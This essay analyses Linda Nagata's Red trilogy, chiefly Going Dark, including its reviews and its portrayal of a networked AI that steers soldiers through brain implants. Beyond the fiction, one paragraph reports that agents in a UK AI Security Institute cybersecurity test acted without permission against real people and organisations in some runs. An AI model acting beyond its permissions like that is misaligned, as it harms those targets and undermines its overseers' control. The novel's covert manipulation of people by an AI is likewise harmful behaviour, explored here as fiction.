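# Linda Nagata's Going Dark (2015) and how the Red trilogy ends

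## The Red trilogy before Going Dark

*Going Dark* (2015) is a near-future military novel by the American science fiction writer Linda Nagata. It is the last book of a trilogy about the Red, an artificial intelligence that nobody deliberately built or controls. The Red has spread across the world's networks and steers events and people for reasons it does not explain. The narrator, James Shelley, is a former US Army officer whom nearly everyone believes dead, and he leads a covert squad whose missions the Red assigns. Publishers Weekly's reviewer of *Going Dark* called the Red inscrutable and apparently dedicated to avoiding nuclear war. The ending interests people who think about AI because Nagata has to decide what becomes of people living with an intelligence that may mean well and that nobody can switch off.

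Nagata, who lives in Hawaii, became known in the 1990s for novels about nanotechnology. SF Encyclopedia's *Nagata, Linda* records a Locus Award for her first novel, *The Bohr Maker* (1995), and a Nebula Award for the novella "Goddesses" (2000). Critics liked the early books more than buyers did. After *Memory* (2003) had little success, she stopped publishing novels for years and worked as a web programmer. She returned in 2011 by self-publishing her fiction.

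### From a short story to three novels

The Red first appears in Nagata's story *Nightside on Callisto*, published in Lightspeed in 2012. Nagata said in the magazine's *Author Spotlight* that she came up with the Red while writing the story, as an "if this goes on" extension of some current trends, which she did not name. She already suspected that she had the seed of her next novel.

The story is set later than the trilogy. The Red pervades life on Earth and guides the thoughts and actions of billions of people toward goals that nobody can know. The residents of the Shell Cities, a group of orbital habitats, have spent decades keeping it out. The speed of light also helps, because the delay in signals confines the Red to Earth's neighbourhood. Four women, at least three of them about a hundred years old, land on Jupiter's moon Callisto to set up an ice mine. A device hidden in their landing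 pod feeds altered instructions to their ten construction robots, which blow a hole in the roof and kill one of the crew. The other three have to switch the robots off by hand, one at a time, because the mine cannot go ahead without the robots.

The Red itself never appears. The crew sees damaged machines, infers the cause and guesses at the motive (one of them supposes that it wants to stop the Shell Cities from growing). The main character, an old soldier named Jayne, cannot say whether the Red is alive or aware, and she has no opinion on whether it is good. Nagata kept this method in the novels, where people also know the Red only by its effects. But in the trilogy it is often hard to tell whether the Red is the enemy, as it plainly is on Callisto.

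Shelley came from a short story, "Through Your Eyes". Nagata told the critic Andrew Liptak that she had finished the story but not the character, and wondered what happened to him next. From a background detail, she realized that he would end up in the army. In the same interview, Liptak's *Mission Complete*, she said that conscious AI then looked as far away as ever to her, and that she thought storytellers were responding to systems that were already clever without being conscious. In keeping with this view, she left the Red's own status open. Nicoll (2015) writes in *Someone to watch over us*, a review of the first novel, that the Red may or may not be intelligent, but it has goals, can make plans and has the means to carry them out. Its origin is also uncertain, though it may have begun as a marketing program.

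Nagata did not offer the first novel to any publisher. She sent it to a freelance editor, Judith Tarr, who returned it with more than 700 comments. Nagata told readers on Reddit in October 2015 that she was devastated and intermittently furious, but ended up with a much better book that was about 10,000 words longer. Her own company, Mythic Island Press, published it in 2013 as *The Red: First Light*, and it became the first self-published novel to earn a Nebula nomination. (Liptak, in Lightspeed's *Book Reviews* (2016), dates the nomination to 2012, but by Nagata's account the book came out in 2013.) Her agent then persuaded her to try for a traditional contract, and Saga Press, a new science fiction imprint of Simon & Schuster, took the book and two sequels.

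Nagata planned a single novel at first and began to debate whether to write one more or two only as she neared the end. Saga published all three within about four months. In a blog post named after the novel *Going Dark*, Nagata (2015) gave the dates as June 30 for a lightly polished *The Red*, August 18 for *The Trials* and November 3 for *Going Dark*.

### The skullnet and the overlay

Shelley is connected to the Red through army equipment. He serves in a linked combat squad, a small infantry unit whose members share data with one another, with a drone overhead and with a remote command centre called Guidance. Two devices link him personally to this network.

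The first is the overlay, a display worn in the eyes like contact lenses. It shows maps, icons and each soldier's condition, and the wearer controls it mostly by looking at things. In *The Red*, Shelley explains to a new sergeant that the overlay also sends everything he sees and hears straight to Guidance, even when his helmet is off. Its antenna is a gold line tattooed along his jaw, and he has tiny speakers embedded in his ears. In a war zone, the army allows him no other outside connection.

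The second device is the skullnet, which Nagata defines in *Going Dark* as a mesh of fine wires under the scalp, controlled by a simple AI, that monitors and regulates brain activity. This AI is army equipment and has nothing to do with the Red. In the first novel, the soldiers also wear a skullcap for the same purpose.

The skullnet detects the wearer's emotional state and a trained vocabulary of thoughts. In the opening chapters of *Going Dark*, for example, Shelley thinks the words "move out", the skullnet recognises the neural pattern, and his squad hears the order in a flat synthetic version of his voice.

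It acts on the brain as well. When Shelley wants to wake his sleeping soldiers, he gives a command, each soldier's overlay passes it to the skullnet, and they all wake at the same moment with no grogginess. Later, a submarine hatch slams behind him and he flinches, his heart racing. An icon lights up at the edge of his vision to show that the wires are signaling his brain to release chemicals that calm him down, all within about a second. His commander, listening from far away, also notices his reaction and softens his tone, which annoys Shelley almost as much as the icon does.

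In the first novel, Shelley has much less control over himself. Guidance can adjust a soldier's emotions and even pain through the skullcap, and he knows he has come to depend on it. He remarks that the handbook calls the stimulation non-addictive and ought to be revised. Far Beyond Reality's *The Red by Linda Nagata* (2015) quotes a long passage in which he imagines his real self screaming at the bottom of a pit while the skullnet walls off the panic. Somebody else can evidently get into his head as well, and he wonders, "Am I haunted by a hacker? Or is it God?"

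Anyone who gains control of the link that carries readings out of a soldier's head and corrections back into it can use it in the same way. Nicoll recounts that Shelley's superiors look into his uncanny hunches and conclude that someone has subverted his implants and is sending him messages he isn't conscious of. Publishers Weekly's *The Red* (2015) identifies his satellite link as the route. Shelley experiences the messages as a feeling that something is wrong, rather than as orders or a voice, and he cannot tell such a feeling from one of his own. The intrusion is hard for him to notice because the army built the skullnet to change what soldiers feel without drawing their attention to it.

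### *The Red* and *The Trials*

At the start of the first novel, Shelley commands an understaffed squad at Fort Dassari, a border post in the Sahel, the belt of land south of the Sahara. He once protested against war and took a plea bargain that put him in the army instead of prison. He tells his soldiers that defence contractors arranged this war to stay in business. Nagata similarly described her fictional America to Liptak as a country in perpetual low-level war where the extremely wealthy control the government. The trilogy's term for these wealthy people is "dragons".

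Two women matter to Shelley from the first chapter on. Sergeant Jayne Vasquez, known as Jaynie, has just arrived by helicopter. She is five years older than Shelley, has about four times his combat experience and is not easily impressed. She shares her first name and nickname with the old soldier on Callisto. Delphi is the codename of his handler at Guidance, who speaks to him through his helmet and helps him track what is happening in a fight. She later becomes his lover, and Nagata also wrote a 2014 short story about her, "Codename: Delphi".

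No soldier has died under Shelley's command in nine months. One of his men thinks God whispers in the lieutenant's ear, as with King David, but Shelley calls it just a feeling. He seems to know about one attack in advance but still loses both legs in it. The army gives him robotic legs and assigns him to a specialised unit, and people well beyond his squad begin to ask where his warnings come from. Meanwhile, somebody has turned the squad's story into a reality series, which is why strangers recognise his voice two books later.

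Next comes Coma Day, when nuclear bombs aimed at communications networks and data centres go off across the United States and kill tens of thousands of people. A dragon, Thelma Sheridan, is behind the attack. According to Reactor's *Apocalypse Squad* (2015), she wanted to kill the Red, but it survives. Nicoll found her method needlessly dramatic and thought she could have reached the same goal less conspicuously. He may be right, but it is not obvious how. The Red has no single machine to unplug, and destroying it by force means destroying much of what everyone else depends on.

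The damage continues in the third book, where four of the seven soldiers under Shelley have a Coma Day story. One lost his parents and sisters in Seattle. Another's unit in the Sahel went nine days without supplies before insurgents overran it. A third was in Korea, where hostile forces thought the United States was finished and started a war that lasted four and a half hours and, by one officer's estimate, came within minutes of going nuclear.

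Shelley and his comrades decide to bring Sheridan to justice themselves. In the First Light mission, they kidnap her without authorisation and deliver her to a foreign court to face trial for crimes against humanity. Seven of them survive. Nicoll, in *Reviews by Contributor*, summarises the episode with some amusement at the army's view of its legality. The second novel opens five months after their return, with the seven sitting around a cheap table in a Washington courthouse, in the excerpt printed in AbeBooks' *The Trials*.

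Shelley and his fellow soldiers face a court martial and a possible death sentence. They plan to use the trial to expose the corruption they believe forced them to act. Much of the public supports them, but others see soldiers with wires in their heads as close to automata. The president pardons them because, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Trials* (2015), public opinion is overwhelmingly in their favour. Shelley leaves the army and goes to New York, where he meets Delphi.

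Shelley's civilian life does not last. Assassins come after him, and the Red, which used to warn him, apparently no longer protects him. Other billionaires turn out to still have nuclear devices. The private organisation that sponsored First Light recruits the old squad to find them, and the hunt takes the squad across the country and over the Atlantic. Rumours of the Red have by now reached the public, and Shelley has more reason than anyone to wonder how much of what he does is his own idea. *Two Weeks!* (Nagata, 2015), a post announcing the book, includes cover copy that raises the question of whether his choices are his or the Red's, and whether the answer matters with millions of lives at stake.

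The last warhead is in orbit, and Shelley goes up after it. *A Thief in the Night* (Nicoll, 2016) gives the official version, in which Shelley died when his spaceplane blew up. In fact he comes down in the Pacific, where Major William Kanoa pulls him out of the water and offers him a place in Existential Threat Management (ETM), a secret organisation of officially dead soldiers who carry out missions that the Red assigns. Shelley accepts, hoping to do some good, and does not tell Delphi or Jaynie that he is alive.

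*Going Dark* begins about eighteen months later, two days before Christmas, in the torpedo room of a US Navy submarine under the Arctic ice. Shelley, a twenty-five-year-old captain, commands ETM Strike Squad 7-1. He has a lieutenant and six soldiers with him, and army records list them all as killed in action or dead of wounds.

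## How the Red chooses missions and what it seems to want

The Red gives Shelley's squad its targets without explaining them, so the soldiers have to work out the reasons themselves. Shelley sets out his theory about one kind of assignment, the look-and-see mission, in the opening pages of *Going Dark*.

The Red learns about the world through networks, where most of what people do leaves some trace. Occasionally it meets security it cannot get through. ETM's soldiers assume that a secret kept that well is dangerous and possibly an existential threat, meaning something that could end human civilisation. The Red then sends them to break in, take over the site and find out what is there.

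This makes some sense, since people building a weapon that could kill millions would presumably hide it from the Red if they could. But plenty of other people have secrets, and the squad's last two look-and-see missions both turned up illicit drug labs, which ETM would normally leave alone. As the Red gets better at seeing into ordinary places, a larger share of the places it can't explain will belong to rich, secretive people, few of whom are likely to be planning the end of the world. Shelley suspects that the Red keeps ordering these raids because it is searching for one particular operation, though he has no idea what that operation is. If he is right, the Red might be willing to accept a few wasted raids.

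The soldiers also start missions without knowing what they will find. Nine months earlier, Shelley's lieutenant, Ray Logan, was training troops in Bolivia when his commanding officer sent his squad along on a local unit's raid. Logan correctly argued that the intelligence was wrong. The local soldiers kicked in the door, found only children and opened fire anyway. Logan tells Shelley that he hates look-and-see missions, and Shelley silently agrees.

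### Palehorse Keep

The novel opens with a mission codenamed Palehorse Keep. Its target is Deep Winter Sigil, an exploratory oil-drilling platform spending the winter in a part of the Arctic that Canada wants to claim. Something unusual is going on in the platform's laboratories, and the Red cannot find out what. According to Barnes & Noble's *The Red Trilogy Offers a Thrilling Hybrid of Military Action*, the squad goes to investigate a bioweapons lab. Shelley tells Logan, whose mother is Canadian, that the lab's work may have nothing to do with Canada's government or even with a Canadian company, and that the squad has no interest in settling a territorial dispute.

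The lab turns out to be doing medical research. On the Goodreads page for *Funkstille* (the novel's German title), a reader named Rachel calls the work fairly innocuous, though potentially profitable. Another reader there, Michael Burnam-Fink, describes it as secret pharmaceutical work and mentions a shootout with mercenaries. So the platform had a secret worth guarding, but probably a commercial one. The raid killed people, some of them innocent, and Publishers Weekly's reviewer says it produced no evidence of anything illegal.

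Then the squad's transport out is late, the escape plan falls apart, and the soldiers struggle to get away. The review *Going Dark by Linda Nagata* traces serious consequences to this trouble and takes it as evidence that nobody can trust the Red.

Reviewers differ on how serious the consequences are. Publishers Weekly's reviewer describes a small war that could escalate, while Michael Hicks, on Goodreads, describes superpowers on the edge of all-out warfare. The cover copy that Nagata published with the excerpt describes an accidental war caused by the Red's increasingly erratic behaviour. An attack on a platform in disputed waters by soldiers in uniforms without insignia would give several governments a reason to suspect one another. Nicoll remarks that the squad, which is supposed to contain existential threats, may have become one itself.

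Any explanation of the Red's behaviour has to account for three quite different mistakes: a wrong guess about a lab, a late pickup and a failure to foresee how governments would react.

### What the Red cannot do

Minutes before the raid, Alex Tran, who is on his first mission with the squad, jokes that with the Red on their side they are superheroes and cannot lose. Shelley is furious, partly with himself for not having trained Tran better. He warns the soldiers that the Red can make mistakes and doesn't know everything, and that its reach and ability to react are limited. It has only limited concern for their welfare and may not share their interests. It sometimes helps, but they must plan as if it won't.

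Tran argues back, and he has a point, because the squad could not operate without the Red. The squad travels on a US Navy submarine even though the army does not know the squad exists, and Burnam-Fink mentions forged orders and a hideout on an army base in Texas. Tran has also heard from Logan that the Red gave the squad the help it needed on its previous mission. Shelley admits that this happens, but asks why the Red would send soldiers in at all if it could control the situation.

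The Red can take over machines and redirect whole organisations if it can reach them through a network. On a platform that shuts it out, it needs somebody to walk in and look. Look-and-see missions therefore take the squad to the places where the Red is least able to help. This doesn't fully prove Shelley's argument that the Red's power is limited, because a more powerful Red might still prefer to use soldiers whom everyone believes dead and no government would acknowledge. The argument also doesn't show whether the Red cares what happens to them. Shelley's view on that probably comes from experience, since the warnings that used to protect him seemed to stop in *The Trials*.

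Tran accepts that the soldiers may have to get themselves out of trouble, but he stays enthusiastic. Shelley has noticed that religious recruits don't struggle with the Red's limits, and he blames Tran's difficulty on a love of comics and superhero films. Nicoll notes with some amusement that Tran turns out to be rather good at guessing what sort of thing will happen next.

### Why the missions go wrong

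In Rachel's summary, Shelley wonders after the Arctic whether the Red has broken into fragments, whether somebody has compromised it, whether it is fighting other AIs, or whether it has goals that humans cannot understand.

He already half believes that the Red is fragmented before the raid. While lecturing Tran, he thinks that the Red might have several aspects, not all of them coordinated, but he doesn't tell the squad. The idea suits a program spread over many computers, where one part could easily act on information that another lacks. Andrew Liptak, in Lightspeed, similarly reads the Red as an intelligence but not necessarily an individual, with parts that may work against others. This would explain the late pickup well, since one part could send the squad in while another failed to arrange the way out. It doesn't explain as well why the Red picked the wrong lab.

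Deception would explain the choice of lab better. Liptak writes that flaws are beginning to show in how the Red works, and that people can fool, manipulate and ultimately control it. Nicoll says the recent missions make it look almost half-blind. The look-and-see method is also easy to abuse. Anybody who knew that the Red treats secrecy as a sign of danger could mislead it without breaking into it, by guarding a harmless building heavily enough and waiting for soldiers to attack. None of the reviewers says that this happened at Deep Winter Sigil, where the secret was real.

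The novel goes further than deception by giving the Red opponents with their own tools. These tools are local AIs, smaller artificial intelligences that are separate from the Red or may have split off from it. One Goodreads reader says the book has shown by its end that various powers are trying to influence the Red through them, and found hints that somebody had partly compromised it. When Shelley's unit comes back under American control, his new commanders tell him about a campaign of murder and sabotage that, Nicoll explains, would give power to a tiny minority and do great harm to everyone else. Nicoll suggests that the culprit may be a thing rather than a person. Liptak describes people who want to control the Red to rule the world.

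Thelma Sheridan only wanted to destroy the Red, while these people want to keep it running and control what it does. This is arguably worse for everyone else, because whoever controlled the Red would gain its access to the world's networks and the squad of soldiers who follow its orders.

Tim Hicks, another Goodreads reader, was not convinced that a local AI could work out that the Red exists and needs to be tricked. His objection has some force if local AIs are simple machines like the one in a skullnet, but less if they are offshoots of the Red, as Michael Hicks thinks they may be, because an offshoot might already know how the Red works. In that case, the fragment and local AI theories would be hard to tell apart, since a piece of the Red that had drifted away and begun to pursue other goals would be both a fragment and a rival.

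The remaining theory is that the Red knows what it is doing and humans cannot follow it. Lindsay, also on Goodreads, calls its thought processes alien, and Nicoll writes of urges that humans do not understand. The publisher describes the missions as nudging history away from existential threats without making the world more orderly, and uses the phrase "managed chaos", which suggests that disorder may be part of the method. Perhaps the Red saw the small Arctic war coming and accepted it. But no mission could count as evidence against this theory, because any failure might be a success by some standard that nobody knows.

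The local AI theory has the best support, since several reviewers independently describe other AIs or people trying to influence the Red. Their accounts don't rule out the fragment theory, and probably no single theory explains everything that went wrong in the Arctic. Tim Hicks raises the more ordinary possibility that someone in the chain of command is responsible, and he thinks Nagata was careful not to say.

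### An advertising program?

The recurring theory about the Red's origin is that it began as a marketing program. Liptak calls it perhaps "a marketing program run amok" but adds that it might be something else. Burnam-Fink says more specifically that the Red grew out of an advertising algorithm and wants to make happy endings for people, whatever that might mean. He thought the idea had potential and was disappointed that Nagata did little with it.

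An origin in advertising would explain much of the Red's behavior. An advertising program collects information about people, predicts what each of them will respond to, and tries to influence them without giving orders. The Red does much the same to Shelley, but through his skullnet as well as a screen. A program built to satisfy customers might also keep trying to please people, in some sense, after it had developed beyond its original purpose. It would not need to love them or even know that they exist as people. But the Red's origin is weak evidence about its present goals, especially if other people's AIs have interfered with it since.

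The theory also fits what Nagata was saying about real AI when the trilogy came out. In *SF Signal Interview & Storybundle*, Nagata (2015) complained that the term "artificial intelligence" means different things to different people. She said that in the standard science fiction plot, a complex program becomes self-aware, begins to act like a human and so becomes a nuisance. She did not think this was a very useful transformation. In early November 2015, she announced on her blog the interview in which she told Liptak about systems that are clever without being conscious. The Red is far more capable than any system of that time, but it has more in common with those systems than with the self-aware program of the standard plot.

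Nagata's later comments are mainly about how much of the trilogy's world was already real. Nagata (2016) linked to a report on US Marines training to fight drones and to manage without communications, and compared it with the last action sequence of *Going Dark*. She said in *10 Questions with Nebula Award Winner @LindaNagata* (2017) that AI, big data, oligarchs and surveillance were among the things that had seemed like science fiction a few years before. She wrote in *The breakout novel that wasn’t* (2025) that the first Red novel had "held up almost too well", but didn't say which parts she meant.

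AI has changed a great deal since 2015. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, described an internet filling up with AI agents that run accounts and talk to one another. Sloan (2026), in *The human voice*, recommended the note in which Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. In one cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

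### Does the Red mean well?

The best evidence in the Red's favour is that it seems determined to prevent nuclear war and, according to Nicoll, works tirelessly to limit human chaos and curb oligarchy. Liptak sees Shelley's first two books as a campaign to make the world safer one nuclear weapon at a time. He takes the trilogy's main point to be that humanity is self-destructive, and that a few powerful people can ruin the world in pursuit of their own goals. If he is right, someone has to restrain such "dragons", and the Red at least tries. ETM's soldiers believe in this work enough to leave the people they love.

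However, Lindsay writes on Goodreads that the Red does not hesitate to sacrifice its "pieces", and another reader there says it is ready to sacrifice Shelley himself. The second reader still doesn't think the Red is evil, since it may be sacrificing a few people for the good of many. That defence would be easier to accept if the Red chose its targets well, but people died on Deep Winter Sigil even though there was no plague to prevent.

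The Red may also be protecting itself. Burnam-Fink says it sends the squad against threats to its own existence as well as threats to world security, and the two are hard to separate. After Coma Day, an AI that cared only about surviving would also want to eliminate nuclear weapons and weaken dragons, the same actions that make the Red look benevolent.

Bioweapons are a better test of whether the Red is interested only in itself, because germs don't damage data centres and a purely self-interested AI would have less reason to hunt for them. The squad's search for a bioweapons lab is therefore some evidence that the Red wants more than its own survival. It isn't decisive, since people maintain the machines that the Red runs on, and the Red would presumably not last long without them.

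Even if the Red does want to protect humanity, it could still do it badly, as the Arctic raid suggests, because it can't see into a locked laboratory. It would also still answer to nobody. In Bolivia, Logan told his commanding officer that the intelligence was faulty. The officer ignored him, but that officer had superiors who could in principle have punished him. In ETM, Logan can complain to Shelley, who privately agrees with him and gives the order anyway. Neither of them can make the Red explain itself, and the families of the dead on the platform don't even know that it sent anyone. Shelley does offer Tran the chance to stay behind on the submarine, but Tran turns it down.

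## How far Shelley acts freely, and where the novel leaves him

Tran's refusal to stay on the submarine is less free than it looks, because Shelley makes the offer about five minutes before the drop, in front of the whole squad. They all run FaceValue, an app that reads tone and expression and detects lies, so Tran can't hide what he thinks. He takes the offer as an insult and answers that they are fighting Armageddon and he is in ETM for the duration. A proud young soldier in any army could give the same answer under that pressure, without anyone manipulating his brain.

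Shelley wants Tran's reasons for going to be realistic, so he tells him never to trust the Red. A few hours later, Shelley realises he hasn't taken his own advice. The squad's pilot needed forged orders to refuel at a military post on Ellesmere Island. Everyone assumed the Red would make the orders work, and nobody planned another way to get fuel.

Nagata's (2015) synopsis in *Going Dark is Now Available*, posted on publication day, described the soldiers around Shelley as "enhanced, and controlled, just as he is". The control works through his brain, what he knows, his faked death and his own beliefs. He can notice some of these influences much more easily than others.

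### Operating

The squad says a soldier is "operating" when the Red gets into his head and he feels what he needs to do. This happens to Shelley during the raid in the opening chapter. As the mercenaries' helicopter gets ready to leave the platform, the skullnet icon lights up in his display and he is suddenly certain that he must stop it. Major Kanoa, who commands the squad remotely, points out that the pilot is a civilian. Shelley stands up on a block of ice with no cover and fires four bursts at the engine. When Kanoa asks whether he is operating, Shelley confirms that he is.

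When the icon fades, Shelley loses his confidence and his hands shake. He would like to believe that the Red calculated beforehand how exposed he would be, but he doesn't. The pilot manages to land, one of the mercenaries shoots her, and the mercenaries continue on foot. Their precious cargo turns out to be bacteria stolen from the medical research, so Shelley's certainty did not indicate whether his shot was worth taking.

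In the scene on the ice, the icon helps Shelley notice that the Red is acting on him, and he says so aloud. It doesn't help him resist, and he still wants to take the shot because the Red has changed what he wants. Barnes & Noble's reviewer says the Red forces Shelley to do things against his will, which doesn't quite describe this scene.

Shelley might not always want to resist. On the flight back to the platform, the whole squad feels sudden dread just before Kanoa reports a Chinese fighter closing in, and the soldiers jump out before a missile destroys their helicopter. He calls the feeling "manufactured anxiety" and can tell it from his own fears, although it drowns them out.

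A slow change would be harder to detect. Earlier that night, Kanoa jokes that Shelley's settings need adjusting, and Shelley asks whether he and the medical staff really do change who the soldiers are. Kanoa avoids the question and tells him to concentrate. Soon afterwards, Shelley looks for the icon, doesn't see it, and concludes that nothing is interfering with him. But the icon shows bursts of activity, so if somebody had gradually altered his normal state, he might see no icon and simply feel like himself.

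### What he knows and whom he has left

Shelley gets most of his information from Kanoa, who gets much of it from two civilian analysts working with powerful AIs that can use surveillance the Red provides. Shelley can question what he is told. When he sees an unexpected helicopter on the platform, he is troubled that both the analysts and the Red missed it, and he considers suggesting that they call off the mission but decides against it. Kanoa then finds a flight plan for a routine supply run, and the squad goes on. Shelley can refuse to act on what he hears, but he has no good way to tell whether the Red is hiding something from him or doesn't know it either.

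Shelley's faked death is the easiest form of control to see. He knows he left Delphi and Jaynie, and he sometimes finds it hard to forgive Kanoa for giving him the choice. He kept track of Delphi for a while, but stopped once she had set up a company with Jaynie and seemed likely to be all right. He could presumably have contacted her, at some risk to everyone in ETM, but the longer he kept up the pretense, the more he would have had to explain. Faking his death also cut him off from the people who had known him and might have noticed if he changed. When Jaynie meets him again, she asks almost at once whether there is anything human left under his helmet.

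That leaves Shelley's own belief in the work. He hopes that ETM can undo some of the damage he has seen and make the suffering worthwhile, but he admits he doesn't know whether it will. As Nicoll puts it, following the Red makes sense only as long as Shelley can convince himself that his often deplorable actions serve the greater good. Nobody has to put this belief in his head electronically. If the work isn't worth doing, he left Delphi for nothing, so he has a strong reason to keep believing in it.

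### Can he consent to this?

Consent usually counts when people know what they are agreeing to and can change their minds later. Kanoa offered Shelley work for the Red on the night he pulled him out of the Pacific, once Shelley had stopped shivering. Shelley already had a skullnet, and the Red had been influencing him since the first novel, so it could have influenced his decision. The opening chapter contains no evidence that it did, and Shelley had reasons of his own to accept. But he can't tell from how free the choice felt, because the Red can change how a choice feels.

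Altered feelings do not always cancel consent. A patient can agree, with a clear head, to a sedative that she knows will stop her worrying about an operation, and she can complain after it wears off. Shelley's shot at the helicopter is roughly similar, because he knew that operating was part of the job and he judged the episode harshly as soon as it ended. The analogy fails if the Red or the medical staff can change his ordinary state of mind, because he would then have no clear-headed time when he could object.

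Steve Garriott, a reader on Goodreads, wonders whether everyone has an internal Red, given how little scientists know about the brain. Nobody chooses all the causes of their own wishes, but the Red differs from most of those causes because it has a use for Shelley and can adjust his feelings when it needs him to do something.

Siderite objects more harshly in the blog review *The Trials (The Red #2) and Going Dark (The Red #3)*, comparing the story to an ode to Stockholm syndrome, in which captives come to side with their captors. The blogger complains that Shelley is repeatedly coerced into missions that seem pointless, then convinces himself that they are necessary and even his duty. The brain stimulation also cuts the reader off from his motives. Charles Cohen, on Goodreads, similarly finds an almost religious, unquestioning trust in the Red.

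"Unquestioning" is wrong, at least about Shelley, who hardly talks like a captive who has come to love his captor. He tells his squad that the Red is not on the side of the angels, and he wonders whether the mercenaries might be the good guys. When Jaynie calls him God's favourite, he thinks "God's favorite toy" may be closer. He also concludes that the raid wasted time and lives.

Siderite's objection is harder to answer, because Shelley's doubts seldom change what he does. He hates look-and-see missions but leads them anyway. In the Arctic, Kanoa orders him to take Jaynie's helicopter and go. He disobeys long enough to take off his helmet and talk to her, then follows the order. His doubts show that he can still think critically about the Red, but not that he can refuse it, which he can do only by leaving.

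### Delphi, Jaynie and Mars

Jaynie offers Shelley a way out in the first chapter. After the helicopter chase, the squad reaches Tuvalu Station, a few linked tents on the ice where a private group is testing whether people could live on Mars. Jaynie is there, no longer wearing her skullcap. She has bought into a one-way expedition to Mars, and according to Rachel, a Goodreads reader, Delphi is working toward Mars too. Jaynie tells Shelley that Delphi never believed he was dead. She asks him to stay, promises him a place on the expedition and says that they will get the wires out of his head.

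Shelley had helped Jaynie and Delphi get a fortune so that Jaynie could build a refuge beyond the Red's influence. By his own account, Mars would be such a refuge, presumably because of the same signal delay that helps protect the Shell Cities. But he calls the plan suicide, since Mars has no air and the settlers could never come back. On the flight out, he also thinks about how far beyond his help Delphi and Jaynie would be when something went wrong. These are sensible objections to a one-way trip, and anyone could think of them without an AI's influence.

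Jaynie asks whether something sent Shelley to tell her this, and he answers, "Maybe." He doesn't believe that he met her by chance. The Red might want to prevent a settlement out of its reach. The squad also had an ordinary reason to go to Tuvalu, which had an agreement with the oil platform to help in emergencies and was the nearest shelter with a helicopter. But that doesn't explain why Jaynie was there that night.

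Nagata doesn't mention the skullnet icon while they talk, so Shelley's refusal may be entirely his own. But the wires are still in place when he refuses, and the offer he turns down includes removing them. He could have asked Jaynie to remove the skullnet first and decided about Mars afterwards. Perhaps he had no time, since the squad was in a hurry to leave, but he doesn't seem to consider it.

He also tells her that neither of them is going, which is odd from a man worried about losing control of his own life. He says everyone now has to be visible and accountable, and if she keeps her secrets too close, somebody like him will kick in her door. Cohen objects on Goodreads that the novel never addresses what such transparency would mean for minorities, when those in power have so often used surveillance to oppress people. Shelley doesn't consider this either, and the rule hardly applies to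 him because he is officially dead and works for an organisation that appears in no public record.

### Back under army command

After the Arctic raid, somebody exposes the squad. Nicoll calls the culprit a disgruntled member of 7-1. On Goodreads, Michael Hicks mentions a traitor, and Michael Burnam-Fink says it was the unit's intelligence contractor. All three descriptions would fit one of the two civilian analysts. The United States then takes the unit back by force. Shelley had never moved very far from the army, since the unit's hideout in Texas was the closed training centre where he had learned to use his robotic legs.

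Rachel says the soldiers dislike the change of command but go on several new missions. Andrew Liptak writes in Lightspeed that these are increasingly dangerous and take place in the Middle East. The squad also works with people it might once have fought. Burnam-Fink mentions a jovial Russian arms dealer, probably the character named Leonid. Tim Hicks, also on Goodreads, found Leonid hard to believe as a benevolent uncle, given his past.

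The army has some advantages over the Red. Shelley's new commanders explain more than the Red does, which gives him reasons he can dispute. Army officers also answer to courts and governments, at least in principle. In *The Trials*, Shelley could leave after his pardon, whereas ETM has no courts and no obvious way to resign.

But the army hardly offers Shelley freedom. It first got him through a plea bargain, and it designed the skullnet. It also takes him back without asking, whereas ETM had asked him to join. The change of command doesn't clearly free him from the Red either, since Rachel isn't sure whether the Red, the American government or both are directing the later hunt.

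The soldiers eventually have to decide whom to obey. Letson (2017), reviewing Nagata's later novel *The Last Good Man*, wrote that the trilogy put more emphasis on "uncertain and shifting loyalties" than that book did. Tim Hicks thought the plot came close to the cliché of the tough soldier who won't take orders from senior officers, but that the squad's discussion of whom they should be loyal to, and why, saved it. He doesn't say what they decide. Barnes & Noble's reviewer describes a climax about trust that pushes Shelley and his squad to their emotional limits.

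The discussion matters because the soldiers no longer take obedience for granted. On the submarine, Shelley could warn Tran about the Red and still expect him to carry out its mission. Now the soldiers are asking whether anyone should give them missions, and they can compare at least two possible masters.

### The last mission

The publisher's description on the page with Nagata's excerpt is a poor guide to the ending. According to it, Shelley's missions eventually take him into orbit, but Michael Hicks writes on Goodreads that the story stays on Earth, with only a brief mention of people preparing for Mars. In the description Shelley is also a sniper, although in the novel he is the squad's captain and Rosanna Roman is its marksman. The description may reflect an earlier plan for the book. The phrase "managed chaos" also comes from this description, so it is weak evidence about the Red's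 methods.

A Goodreads reader named Charles gives the fullest account of the last scenes. The final mission reminded him of an updated *Black Hawk Down*, the story of a 1993 American raid in Somalia that became a long street battle. Shelley's squad may lose its communications during the mission, judging by the comparison with Marines in Nagata's *Links, News, and Recommendations* (2016). If so, the Red might lose its route into his head for a while. That would be a good time for him to find out what he thinks without it, but Charles doesn't mention this.

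One reviewer says the big turn comes when Shelley realises he has lost his free will and then quits the Red. Publishers Weekly's reviewer says Shelley worries increasingly that he isn't in full control of his actions and impulses, so the realisation has been coming for some time. Liptak, in Lightspeed, says Shelley ends up almost ready to die for what he believes in, "but not quite".

If Shelley had lost his free will completely, it is hard to see how he could quit. Perhaps the Red could push him strongly at particular moments but never controlled his longer-term decisions, and he finally made one that went against the Red. Or the Red may have had no more use for him and let him go. Shelley himself might not be able to tell which of these happened, just as he couldn't be sure who had decided that he should join. It would be easier to believe in his freedom if he had the skullnet taken out,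 but Charles doesn't say whether he does.

Charles writes that Shelley ends up "On the Beach with the girl, at least temporarily". The girl is almost certainly Delphi, whom Charles elsewhere in the review calls the love of Shelley's life. The beach may be a real one or a joking reference to the novel *On the Beach*, about people waiting to die after a nuclear war. *Going Dark by Linda Nagata* describes Shelley's personal story as somewhat incomplete, and he learns only part of the truth about the Red. The Red is still at large when he quits and can presumably find other soldiers.

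## How reviewers judged the ending, and what Nagata said about it

The ending satisfied some reviewers and irritated others. *Publishers Weekly* called *Going Dark* a "fitting conclusion" for readers who had loved the first two books, and praised the camaraderie among the soldiers. The reviewer found Shelley idealistic and not always pleasant, but didn't complain of any loose ends.

Barnes & Noble's reviewer was also enthusiastic, mostly about the pace and the technology, and advised fans of military science fiction to read all three books in a row. The reviewer thought the characters got "lost in the commotion" as the threats grew, and said little about how the book ends. Nagata's page for the novel quotes a second review on the same bookseller's blog, which calls the trilogy "unparalleled among modern milSF" (military science fiction). Authors pick such lines to sell books, so it is hard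 to know whether that reviewer had reservations.

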